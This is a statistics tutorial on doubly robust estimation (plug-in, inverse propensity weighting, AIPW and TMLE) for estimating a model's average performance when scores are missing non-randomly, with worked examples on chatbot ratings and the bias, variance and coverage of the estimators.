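# Doubly robust estimation for evaluating machine-learning models: bias, variance and coverage with flexible or overconfident nuisance models

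## Estimating a model's performance from incomplete scores

Doubly robust estimation is a statistical method for estimating an average when some values are missing and the missing ones are not a random selection. Statisticians developed it for surveys that some people do not answer, studies that some patients leave, and comparisons of treatments that were not assigned at random. Evaluators of machine-learning models face the same problem when they want a system's average score over all the cases it handles but have scores for only some of them. The method uses two models, one that predicts the missing scores and one that estimates how likely each case was to receive a score. Its estimate approaches the true average as data accumulate if either model is correct.

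Incomplete scores arise in several settings. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider crowdworkers who rate the safety of a chatbot's answers, some of whom decline to rate highly sensitive content while others abandon the task midway. In medicine, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, asked how well a lung cancer diagnosis model built on data from a screening trial would predict among all Americans eligible for screening, for whom a national survey supplied patient characteristics but no diagnoses. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider a streaming platform that wants to judge a new recommendation policy from the logs of an old one. The logs record whether a user played the item on the home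 page, but contain no such record for items the old policy left out.

### Notation

X denotes what the evaluator knows about a case, Y is the case's score, and R equals 1 if the evaluator observed the score and 0 otherwise. A case with characteristics X has an expected score μ(X) and a probability π(X) that R = 1, called its propensity. The target θ is the average of Y over all cases of interest, scored or unscored. A hat marks an estimate.

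| Case | X | Y | R = 1 when | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ratings | the rater, the prompt and the answer | the safety rating | the rater completes the rating | mean rating over all answers |
| Lung cancer model | the patient's characteristics | the size of the model's prediction error | the patient comes from the trial, which recorded diagnoses | mean error among people eligible for screening |
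| Recommendations | the user and the occasion | whether the user plays the item | the logged item is the one the new policy would pick | share of recommendations that users would play under the new policy |

An outcome model μ̂(X) predicts the score from X, and a propensity model π̂(X) estimates the probability that the score is observed. Statisticians call both nuisance models because the evaluator needs them only to estimate θ. X can include any information available for every case. In the two-stage design of *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), for example, a language model rates every item and people rate a subsample, so the language model's rating becomes part of X and helps predict the human rating.

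### A running example

Suppose that half the prompts put to a system are easy and half are hard. The system succeeds on 0.9 of the easy prompts and 0.5 of the hard ones, so θ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Raters prefer easy work. They rate an easy prompt with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can then expect these counts:

| | Prompts | Rated | Successes among the rated |
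|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

The plain average of the rated prompts is 410/500 = 0.82. Easy prompts make up half of the traffic but 80% of the rated prompts, so the average gives them too much weight: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If raters had skipped prompts at random, the rated prompts would have had the same mix as the traffic, and the plain average would have been fine.

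Bias is the amount by which an estimator misses the true value on average over repeated samples. Here it is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. Variance measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next, and its square root is the standard error. An evaluator with only one sample has to estimate the standard error too. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains θ, which should be 95%. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial for statisticians, names bias and intervals of the wrong width as the two sources of poor coverage.

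In the example, bias alone causes the poor coverage. With 500 rated prompts, the standard error of the plain average is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or about 0.017, so a typical interval runs from 0.79 to 0.85 and coverage is practically zero. With 50 rated prompts, the standard error is about 0.054, and roughly 40% of the intervals include the true value of 0.70. More ratings of the same kind therefore reduce coverage, because the interval narrows around 0.82 instead of 0.70.

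Even moderate bias can undermine confidence intervals. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, give a rule of thumb that intervals begin to deteriorate once the bias exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation. In their simulated population, the true mean is 210, half the units respond, and the respondents' mean is 200. They do not consider this gap, a quarter of the population's standard deviation, severe, but it makes intervals based on respondents alone badly unreliable. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, found the same problem with real annotations of language-model conversations. They took nearly 82,000 messages from the public OpenAssistant collection and hid some of the human annotations according to each message's content, role and language. Intervals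 computed from the remaining annotations missed the true averages.

### The two assumptions

To get from the rated cases to θ, the evaluator has to assume two things. The first is that cases alike in X have the same expected score whether anyone observed the score or not:

E[Y | X, R = 1] = E[Y | X, R = 0] = μ(X).

This condition has several names, including missing at random, ignorability and exchangeability. The second assumption is overlap, or positivity, which requires π(X) > 0 for every kind of case in the target population. Under both assumptions, θ equals the average of μ(X) over the target population. We can learn μ from the scored cases and how common each value of X is from all the cases.

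The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the assumption allows raters to skip some kinds of prompts more often than others. In the running example, raters skip hard prompts four times as often as easy ones. The assumption still holds if, among prompts of the same difficulty, the decision to rate is unrelated to whether the model succeeds.

That last condition fails if raters of hard prompts are more likely to respond when the answer is a failure. Suppose they rate a failed answer with probability 0.3 and a successful one with probability 0.1. Half the answers to hard prompts fail, so the rating rate for hard prompts is still 0.2 and the evaluator still sees 100 of them rated. But only 25 of those are successes, so the evaluator concludes that the system succeeds on a quarter of hard prompts and estimates θ as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575. A worse system that really did succeed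 on a quarter of hard prompts, and whose answers to them were rated with probability 0.2 regardless of success, would produce the same counts, so no estimator can distinguish the two situations.

User feedback on deployed chatbots plausibly behaves this way. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write that people tend to click a thumb when something delighted them or, more often, when something broke. They cite one production system whose ratings averaged 34% positive, while an adjusted estimate put its quality at 83%. They also simulated such feedback on a public dataset, with scores from the language model GPT-4 standing in for the truth, and found the plain average off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Bayesian models that relied only on the feedback were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response habits fitted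 the counts equally well. A model with outside information about those habits (roughly how often a thumbs-up arrives, and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up) came within 4 to 13 points, an improvement that a more sophisticated formula would not have achieved without that information.

An evaluator without such knowledge can at least use sensitivity analysis, which Zeng and colleagues point to, to work out how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both the score and whether it is missing to change the conclusion. Where possible, it is better to control which cases are scored. If the evaluator draws cases at random, with probabilities that depend only on X, and the raters rate every case they receive, the first assumption holds by construction. Douglas and colleagues note that it also holds for logs from a policy that picks its recommendations at random with known probabilities.

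A failure of overlap is easier to see. If nobody rates hard prompts, the evaluator learns that the system's success rate on easy prompts is 0.9 but learns nothing about the rest, so θ could lie anywhere from 0.45 (if every hard prompt fails) to 0.95 (if none does). An outcome model will still produce predictions for hard prompts, but it extrapolates them from easy ones, and their accuracy depends on a similarity between the two that nobody has tested. A medical equivalent would be a trial that enrolled nobody above a certain age when the target population includes many older patients.

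The data allow a partial check of this assumption, unlike the first. In *Three routes to one answer*, Karim (2026) recommends examining the estimated propensities before choosing an estimator and reporting how many are close to the extremes. He distinguishes structural violations, where some kind of case has no chance of being observed, from practical ones, where the sample contains too few observed cases of some kind or the fitted propensities suggest that it does. Practical violations can result from bad luck or an overfitted propensity model. A plot of the propensities can reveal practical violations, but it cannot prove that structural overlap holds throughout X.

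### The plug-in estimator

Grant both assumptions, and the obvious way to estimate θ is to fit an outcome model to the scored cases, predict a score for every case, and average the predictions:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ μ̂(Xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all n cases. This is the plug-in estimator. In the running example a correct outcome model predicts 0.9 for each easy prompt and 0.5 for each hard one, and the average over 1,000 prompts is 0.70. Other literatures call it regression imputation, the direct method or the conditional loss estimator.

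The accuracy of the plug-in estimate depends entirely on the outcome model. A model that ignores difficulty predicts 0.82 for every prompt, so the plug-in estimate is also 0.82, no better than the plain average. The evaluator may have little sign of the problem, because they can check the model only on scored cases. In a simulation that Kang and Schafer designed to show this, a linear regression on the wrong variables explained 81% of the variance in the outcome among one sample of 100 respondents, and the residuals showed no obvious fault. The danger grows as scored and unscored cases become less alike, since the model has to extrapolate further. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a related weakness in policy evaluation. Analysts typically fit the model of rewards without regard to the new policy, so it may be accurate for actions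 that the new policy rarely takes and poor for those it takes often.

### The weighting estimator

The alternative leaves the scores alone and corrects the mix. Each scored case receives a weight of one over its estimated propensity, so that it stands in for the similar cases that went unscored:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ / π̂(Xᵢ).

This is the weighting estimator, also called inverse propensity weighting (IPW). In the example, each rated easy prompt counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 prompts and each rated hard prompt as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted successes sum to 360 × 1.25 + 50 × 5 = 700, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.70 again.

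Weighting works because, under the first assumption, the expected score among cases with the same X does not depend on R. The average of RY/π(X) among those cases is therefore π(X)μ(X)/π(X) = μ(X), and averaging that over X gives θ. Overlap makes the division by π(X) valid. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which tends to make the estimate more precise.

The form of the weight depends on the target. When the target population is separate from the scored one, as in the lung cancer study, the weight is the odds (1 − π̂)/π̂, scaled to the size of the target sample. For logged recommendations, the weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the logged item divided by the probability that the old policy chose it.

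The weighting estimator needs no model of the scores, but it fails when the propensity model is wrong. If the propensity model assigns every prompt the overall rating rate of 0.5, the estimate is (410/0.5)/1,000 = 0.82, which is again the plain average. Small propensities also cause problems, because a slight error in a number near zero becomes a large error in its inverse.

Whether weighting or the direct method is safer depends on what the evaluator knows. A platform that logged its own action probabilities has the exact propensities, so weighting is the natural choice. Dudík and colleagues find it less prone to bias than the direct method for that reason, though it usually has a much larger variance. The probability that a crowdworker quits or a patient joins a trial is unknown, so π̂ is as much a guess as μ̂.

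### Fitting the nuisance models

Any prediction algorithm can serve as the nuisance learner for either model. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the features in X, passed through an S-shaped logistic curve when the prediction has to be a probability. A random forest grows many decision trees on random variations of the data and averages their predictions. A super learner fits several candidate algorithms, tests each on data held out from its fitting, and combines them with the weights that give the smallest error on the held-out data (Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, 2026, *Super Learner*). The candidates can differ widely, and one of the paper's examples combines a penalised regression, a random forest and the plain mean.

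Forests and super learners don't require the evaluator to specify the form of μ or π in advance, which helps because a wrong specification biases the plug-in and weighting estimators. But the errors of flexible learners generally shrink more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, the rate at which the standard error of an average shrinks. Morrison and colleagues point out that the plug-in and weighting estimators both inherit the slower rate of whichever model they use, and that the usual confidence intervals are then invalid even in large samples. Karim likewise argues that the plug-in's bias may partly cancel in the average but is not guaranteed to become small relative to the standard error, so a nominal 95% interval can contain θ less than 95% of the time.

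## How the doubly robust estimator combines two models

The plug-in estimator fails when the outcome model is wrong, and the weighting estimator fails when the propensity model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts with the plug-in estimate and uses weighting to estimate how far off it is:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ μ̂(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) ].

Statisticians call this standard form augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW.

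Every case contributes its predicted score, μ̂(X). A scored case also contributes the outcome model's error, Y − μ̂(X), multiplied by 1/π̂(X) to represent the errors on similar unscored cases. For an unscored case, R is 0, so the error term is 0 and the missing Y is not needed. The average of the error terms is the correction, which is positive if the outcome model predicts too low and negative if it predicts too high.

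Both simpler estimators are special cases. If the outcome model predicts 0 for every case, only RY/π̂(X) remains, which is the weighting estimator. Without the correction, what remains is the plug-in estimator. The word "augmented" makes more sense after a rearrangement:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ RᵢYᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ)) μ̂(Xᵢ) ].

The doubly robust estimator is the weighting estimator plus an extra term, which averages the outcome model's prediction multiplied by 1 − R/π̂(X). When the propensities are right, R/π̂(X) averages 1 among cases with the same X, so the extra term averages 0 whatever the outcome model predicts. A bad outcome model then adds noise but no bias.

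### Three worked cases

The running example had 360 successes among 400 rated easy prompts and 50 among 100 rated hard ones, and the true average was 0.70.

In the first case, the outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 0.8 for every prompt, but the propensities are correct, at 0.8 for easy prompts and 0.2 for hard ones. The plug-in estimate is 0.80. The model's errors sum to 360 − 400 × 0.8 = 40 on the rated easy prompts and 50 − 100 × 0.8 = −30 on the rated hard prompts. Weighting these sums by the inverse propensities gives 40 × 1.25 + (−30) × 5 = −100. Dividing by the 1,000 prompts gives a correction of −0.10, which lowers the estimate to 0.70.

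Now the estimator uses the true outcome model, which predicts 0.9 for easy prompts and 0.5 for hard ones, but a wrong propensity model, which assigns 0.5 to every prompt. The plug-in estimate is already 0.70. The errors sum to 360 − 360 = 0 on easy prompts and 50 − 50 = 0 on hard ones, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weights, and the estimate stays at 0.70.

When both models are flat, the errors are again 40 and −30, but each now has a weight of 2. The correction is (40 − 30) × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02, and the estimate is 0.82, the same as the plain average of the rated prompts.

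| Outcome model | Propensity model | Plug-in estimate | Correction | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every prompt | true | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| true | 0.5 for every prompt | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 for every prompt | 0.5 for every prompt | 0.80 | +0.02 | 0.82 |

### Why the bias is a product

A short calculation explains all three results. Hold both nuisance models fixed, as if the evaluator had fitted them to separate data, and write μ̂, μ, π̂ and π for their values at X. The bias is the expected contribution of one case minus the true average:

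bias = E[ μ̂ + (R/π̂)(Y − μ̂) ] − E[μ].

Among cases with the same X, a share π has a score, and under the missing-at-random assumption those scores average μ. The expected value of R(Y − μ̂) is therefore π(μ − μ̂), and substituting it gives

bias = E[ μ̂ + (π/π̂)(μ − μ̂) ] − E[μ].

Moving μ inside the first expectation and turning round the sign of the error gives

bias = E[ (μ̂ − μ) − (π/π̂)(μ̂ − μ) ].

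Both terms contain the outcome model's error, so it factors out:

bias = E[ (1 − π/π̂)(μ̂ − μ) ] = E[ (π̂ − π)(μ̂ − μ)/π̂ ].

For each kind of case, the bias is the propensity model's error times the outcome model's error, divided by the estimated propensity. The estimator is called doubly robust because this bias is zero if either the outcome model (μ̂ = μ) or the propensity model (π̂ = π) is correct everywhere, however wrong the other is.

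With the two flat models, both factors are nonzero. For easy prompts the formula gives (0.5 − 0.8)(0.8 − 0.9)/0.5 = 0.06, and for hard prompts (0.5 − 0.2)(0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.18. Half the prompts are easy and half are hard, so the bias is the average of these, 0.12, which matches the gap between 0.82 and 0.70.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derived the same product for logged decisions without assuming that either model was correct. They compared it with the biases of the simpler estimators. The plug-in's bias is the average outcome error, E[μ̂ − μ]. Setting μ̂ = 0 in the product gives the weighting estimator's bias, −E[(π̂ − π)μ/π̂].

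In practice, both models are usually a little wrong. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.6 instead of 0.5 for hard prompts, the propensity model estimates 0.25 instead of 0.2 for them, and both are right about easy prompts. The plug-in estimate is then too high by 0.05 and the weighting estimate is too low by 0.05. The doubly robust estimate is too high by only 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.1/0.25) = 0.01.

Taking the product of the two models' errors also reduces the bias from flexible learners, whose errors shrink more slowly than the standard error of an average. With 10,000 cases, one over the square root of the sample size is 0.01. An outcome model with a typical error of 0.1 could give the plug-in estimate a bias ten times that size. If the propensity model's typical error is also 0.1, the product is 0.01. The bias becomes negligible next to the standard error if the product shrinks faster than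 one over the square root of the sample size, which is the product-rate condition. It holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) points out that one model's error may shrink more slowly than this if the other's shrinks fast enough.

Dividing by π̂ can remove much of this advantage. Even though Karim keeps estimated propensities between 0.025 and 0.975, the general bound on the bias is still 40 times the product of the typical errors. A small bias also doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval. Van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024) explain in *Doubly robust inference via calibration* that when a flexible learner fits only one of the two functions well, the estimate still approaches θ, but its usual confidence interval can fail.

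### Two wrong models

Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, recommended the doubly robust estimator for routine use because it gives the analyst "two chances" to get a nearly correct answer. In their simulations, with samples of 500 and a true mean of 1, a wrong outcome model gave the plug-in estimator a bias of −0.36, and a wrong propensity model gave the weighting estimator a bias of −0.31. The doubly robust estimator's bias was at most 0.02 in absolute value when either model was right. When both were wrong, its bias was −0.32, about the same as for the simpler methods.

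When both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can also be more biased than the plug-in estimate, which uses only the outcome model. The bias formula multiplies the outcome model's error by 1 − π/π̂. If the propensity model overestimates π, this factor lies between 0 and 1, and the correction removes part of the error. If π̂ is less than half of π, the factor is below −1, and the correction overshoots by more than the original error. For example, suppose the outcome model is again 0.1 too high on hard prompts, and the propensity model estimates 0.02 for them when the true value is 0.2. The factor is then −9, so a plug-in estimate that was 0.05 too high becomes a doubly robust estimate that is 0.45 too low.

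Kang and Schafer fitted plausible but wrong models to 1,000 samples of 1,000 units each from the simulated population described earlier, whose true mean is 210. The plug-in estimator, based on ordinary linear regression, had a bias of −0.84 and a root mean squared error (which combines bias and variance) of 1.72. The AIPW estimator had a bias of −21 and a root mean squared error of 157. A few samples with very large weights account for much of that, but AIPW's median error was also larger, at 5.3 compared with 1.2 for the plug-in estimator. When either model was right, AIPW had almost no bias in the same population.

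In a published reply, *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) objected that the simulated population happened to suit linear regression. They reran the study with the observed and missing outcomes swapped, and every doubly robust estimator that Kang and Schafer had considered then had lower bias and mean squared error than the regression. An evaluator with real data cannot tell in advance which situation applies. Robins and colleagues concluded that no single estimator is adequate when the weights vary greatly, and that the analyst should either report how the answer changes across models or not attempt the estimate.

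Comparing the three estimates gives a partial check on the models. Bang and Robins suggest testing whether the doubly robust estimate differs from each of the other two by more than chance. A difference from the weighting estimate would point to a wrong propensity model, and a difference from the plug-in estimate would point to a wrong outcome model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all three estimates can agree on a wrong value, as they can on 0.82 in the running example if both models ignore difficulty. Bang and Robins acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be uncommon.

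### Where the correction comes from

Statisticians can derive the correction from the target's influence function, which describes how the target, θ, would change if the population contained slightly more cases like a given one. The term comes from robust statistics, where it measured how sensitive an estimator is to outliers (*Estimating Structural Target Functions using Machine Learning and Influence Functions*, 2020).

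Write θ as the sum over all kinds of case of μ(x)p(x), where p(x) is the share of cases with X = x. An additional case can change this sum in two ways. It alters the mix, which pulls θ towards the expected score of its own kind, by an amount proportional to μ(X) − θ. If it has a score, it also alters the average score of its kind, by an amount proportional to (Y − μ(X))/π(X). Kinds of case with few scores have a small π(X), so each of their scores counts for more. Together these give the influence function:

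φ = μ(X) − θ + (R/π(X))(Y − μ(X)).

*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of the theory, derives this result in four lines using the product rule for derivatives.

In the running example, adding one success to the 100 rated hard prompts raises their observed success rate by about 0.5/100 = 0.005. Hard prompts are half the traffic, so this raises the estimate of θ by 0.0025. The weighted term in the formula gives the same increase, 5 × (1 − 0.5)/1,000 = 0.0025. The added prompt also changes the mix, which lowers the estimate by 0.0002 because a hard prompt's expected score is 0.2 below the average.

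At the true values of μ, π and θ, the influence function averages zero over the population. With fitted models it generally does not, and the review shows that its average then equals the main part of the plug-in's bias with the sign reversed. The rest of the bias involves only products or squares of errors. The evaluator can therefore estimate the main part from the sample and remove it, which gives exactly the AIPW formula. Statisticians also call the result a one-step estimator because it resembles one step of Newton's method for solving equations.

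### Efficiency when both models are right

The influence function also sets a lower limit on variance. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the form of μ or π, no well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance in large samples than an average of φ. An estimator that reaches this limit is called efficient, and AIPW reaches it when both nuisance models are correct or approach the truth fast enough.

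In the running example with 1,000 prompts, this minimum standard error is about 0.027. The weighting estimator with the true propensities has a standard error of about 0.036, so it would need about 1,800 prompts to match. Weighting is less precise because it multiplies the whole score of a rated hard prompt by 5, whereas AIPW multiplies only the part that the outcome model failed to predict. If raters had scored all 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be lower still, at about 0.014.

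Other doubly robust estimators reach the same limit as AIPW. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, show that when both models are correct, all the usual doubly robust estimators have the same influence function and hence the same large-sample variance. How the analyst fits the two models then doesn't matter in large samples. If only one model is correct, the variances can differ.

The doubly robust estimator can also be less precise than the plug-in estimator if the evaluator somehow knows the correct form of the outcome model. The loss of precision was small in Bang and Robins's simulations. With both models correct, both estimators had a variance of 0.04 when estimating a mean. When estimating a treatment effect, the plug-in estimator had a variance of 0.07 and the doubly robust estimator 0.09.

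### TMLE

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, or TMLE, uses the same two nuisance models as AIPW. Instead of adding a correction to the plug-in estimate, it adjusts the outcome model and then averages the adjusted predictions. Karim describes the procedure for treatment effects. For a single average of scores between 0 and 1, it runs as follows:

1. Fit the outcome model μ̂ and the propensity model π̂.
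2. Convert each prediction to log-odds, logit μ̂ = log(μ̂/(1 − μ̂)), and allow it to shift by a multiple of the inverse propensity: logit μ̂*(X) = logit μ̂(X) + ε/π̂(X).
3. Estimate the single number ε by logistic regression on the scored cases, keeping the original predictions fixed.
4. Apply the shift to every case, scored or unscored, and average the updated predictions μ̂*(X).

Step 3 is the targeting step. Logistic regression chooses the ε at which

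Σ (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − μ̂*(Xᵢ)) = 0.

The left side is the AIPW correction without the division by n, computed with the updated outcome model. Since it is zero, the plug-in estimate from the updated model needs no further correction.

Applying the targeting step to the flat outcome model of 0.8, with the true propensities, gives a fitted ε of about −0.166. This lowers the prediction to about 0.765 for easy prompts and to about 0.635 for hard prompts, which have a larger inverse propensity. The two predictions average 0.70, which is the correct value, and the evaluator only asked for this average. Neither prediction is close to the truth for its own kind of prompt, which is 0.9 for easy prompts and 0.5 for hard ones, and the prediction for easy prompts is worse than before.

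The targeting step keeps the updated predictions and their average between 0 and 1, because a log-odds shift of any size converts back to a number in that range. AIPW adds its correction on the original scale, so its estimate can fall outside the range. Suppose that one rated prompt out of 1,000 has an estimated propensity of 0.001 and a predicted score of 0.5, and that the system succeeds on it. That prompt alone adds 1,000 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.5 to the estimate, which could turn a success rate of 0.70 into an impossible 1.20. For ratings on another bounded scale, such as 1 to 5, the analyst rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 before the targeting step and converts the estimate back afterwards.

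When Robins and colleagues repeated Kang and Schafer's simulation, one observed unit in a sample of 1,000 had an estimated propensity below 1/17,000, so the weighting estimate of a probability could have exceeded 17. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the weighting estimate between 0 and 1. The same change to the AIPW correction keeps the AIPW estimate of a probability below 2, provided the outcome model's predictions are probabilities. Robins and colleagues also point out that, for yes-or-no outcomes, no exactly unbiased estimator can guarantee an estimate between 0 and 1, even with known propensities. When the weights vary greatly, they prefer an estimate in that range to exact unbiasedness.

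An estimate inside the range can still be far from the truth, and TMLE depends on the same inverse propensities as AIPW. When overlap is good, the choice between them may matter little. Karim applied both to data on 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit, to estimate the effect of quitting on body weight. With the same fitted nuisance models, the estimated gain was 3.32 kg for AIPW and 3.33 kg for TMLE, and the 95% intervals ran from about 2.5 to 4.1 kg. In his job-training example, where the treated and untreated groups barely overlapped, the methods gave very different estimates.

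### Origins of the method

Kang and Schafer trace the doubly robust formula, which predates its name, to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 corrected a regression prediction with weighted errors. Survey designers normally know each person's probability of selection, so the estimates remained approximately unbiased in large samples even if the regression was wrong. Later work replaced known selection probabilities with estimated probabilities of response.

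Biostatisticians developed a more general version while working on a different problem, regression with some explanatory variables missing. In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) proposed a class of weighted estimators for cases where the analyst knows or can model the probability that the data are complete. They proved that the best member of the class is efficient, and showed that every well-behaved estimator for the problem is equivalent in large samples to some member of the class.

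Five years later, *Adjusting for Nonignorable Drop-Out Using Semiparametric Nonresponse Models* (Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins, 1999) brought double robustness to prominence. Bang and Robins credit it with showing that the efficient AIPW estimator stays consistent if either model is correct, and with a simple way to compute such an estimator. The analyst adds 1/π̂(X) to the outcome regression as an explanatory variable, refits the regression, and averages the predictions. Refitting makes the weighted errors sum to zero, as the targeting step does in TMLE. In 2005, Bang and Robins extended this regression form to studies that measure people repeatedly and argued for its routine use.

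Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced TMLE the following year. Their method keeps the initial outcome model fixed and estimates only the size of the shift, so any learner can supply the initial model, including a random forest or a super learner.

In 2018 Chernozhukov and colleagues brought these ideas into econometrics as double machine learning. Their method starts from an equation for the target in which small errors in the nuisance models have no first-order effect, a property called Neyman orthogonality. AIPW has this property because its bias is a product of the two models' errors. The method then adds cross-fitting, in which each case receives predictions from nuisance models fitted without it. Karim shows that, for an average treatment effect, double machine learning with the AIPW equation is the same estimator as cross-fitted AIPW. Double machine learning can also use other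 equations. A common version for partially linear models gives more weight to groups in which treatment varies most, so it can estimate something other than the average treatment effect even with perfect nuisance models.

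## Standard errors, overfitting and cross-fitting

The doubly robust estimate is an average of one number per case, so its standard error comes from the same calculation as for any other average. Write the contribution of case i as

ĉᵢ = μ̂(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)).

θ̂ is the average of these contributions. To get the standard error, the evaluator takes the variance of the contributions, divides it by n and takes the square root. For TMLE, the evaluator does the same with the updated predictions.

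With correct nuisance models, the 1,000 prompts of the running example have only six different contributions:

| Prompts | Number | Contribution | Total squared distance from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, rated, success | 360 | 1.025 | 38.0 |
| Easy, rated, failure | 40 | −0.225 | 34.2 |
| Easy, unrated | 100 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Hard, rated, success | 50 | 3.0 | 264.5 |
| Hard, rated, failure | 50 | −2.0 | 364.5 |
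| Hard, unrated | 400 | 0.5 | 16.0 |

The squared distances add up to 721, so the variance is 0.721. The standard error is √(0.721/1,000), or about 0.027, and the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.75. The 100 rated hard prompts account for 87% of the variance because each represents five hard prompts.

In large samples with accurate nuisance models, the variance of a contribution is

V = Var(μ(X)) + E[σ²(X)/π(X)],

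where σ²(X) is the variance of the scores among cases with the same X. Var(μ(X)) reflects the luck of the draw in the mix of cases, and it would remain even if raters scored everything. The other term is the noise in the scores, magnified where scores are scarce. In the example, Var(μ(X)) is 0.04, and the noise term is 0.5 × 0.09/0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25/0.2 = 0.681, which again gives 0.721.

The formula also shows that extra ratings would help most on the hard prompts. If raters scored every easy prompt instead of 80% of them, the standard error would hardly change. If they scored 40% of the hard prompts instead of 20%, it would fall from 0.027 to 0.020.

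Propensities near zero inflate V but do not necessarily make it infinite. Karim gives an example in which X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the propensity is √X/2. The propensity approaches zero as X does, yet the average of 1/π(X) is only 4, because few cases have X close to zero.

### Three sources of error

The variance formula describes an estimator that uses the true μ and π. Let cᵢ be the contribution computed from those true functions and ĉᵢ the one computed from the fitted models. The error of the estimate then splits exactly into three parts:

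θ̂ − θ = [mean(c) − θ] + [mean(ĉ − c) − E(ĉ − c)] + E(ĉ − c).

Here "mean" is the average over the sample, and E is the average over new cases from the same population, with the fitted models held fixed.

The part mean(c) − θ is ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n and is covered by the confidence interval. The other bracketed part is the overfitting term, also called the empirical-process term. It measures the difference between the effect of the models' errors on this sample and their effect on new cases. The last part, E(ĉ − c), is the product of nuisance errors derived earlier, E[(π̂ − π)(μ̂ − μ)/π̂]. The interval doesn't account for the overfitting term or the product term, so it is valid only if both are small compared with 1/√n.

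For the product term, suppose that no estimated propensity falls below some number δ. The term is then at most

(1/δ) × ‖π̂ − π‖ × ‖μ̂ − μ‖,

where the double bars denote a model's root mean squared error. The product-rate condition then comes down to adding exponents. If the errors shrink like n^(−a) and n^(−b), their product shrinks like n^(−(a+b)), so a + b has to exceed 1/2, as it does when each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4). The table sets each error equal to the power of n shown and divides the product by 1/√n:

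| Error of each model | Ratio at n = 1,000 | Ratio at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−0.20) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| n^(−0.25) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| n^(−0.30) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| n^(−0.50) | 0.03 | 0.001 |

If both nuisance errors shrink at the rate n^(−0.30), the condition holds, but the possible bias is still a quarter of 1/√n with a million cases. The condition guarantees a valid interval only in the limit of large samples, so an interval based on a thousand cases may not be valid.

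### When the outcome model memorises the scores

A flexible learner can fit the random noise in its training data as well as the pattern. If the evaluator computes contributions for those same cases, the residuals Y − μ̂(X) are too small. The correction is computed from these residuals, and most of the variance comes from them.

In an extreme case of the running example, the outcome model gives each rated prompt its own score and gives each unrated prompt the score of a similar rated prompt of the same difficulty. Every residual is zero, so the correction disappears and the estimate equals the plug-in estimate. Every contribution is 0 or 1, and their variance is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reported standard error is 0.0145, the same as if raters had scored all 1,000 prompts, because the calculation treats the 500 copied scores as new observations.

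The estimate's actual spread is at least 0.027, because it still depends on only 100 rated hard prompts. The average reported standard error divided by this spread, called the standard-error ratio, is therefore about 0.54 at best. A nominal 95% interval with that ratio covers the true value about 71% of the time, even though this estimator has no bias.

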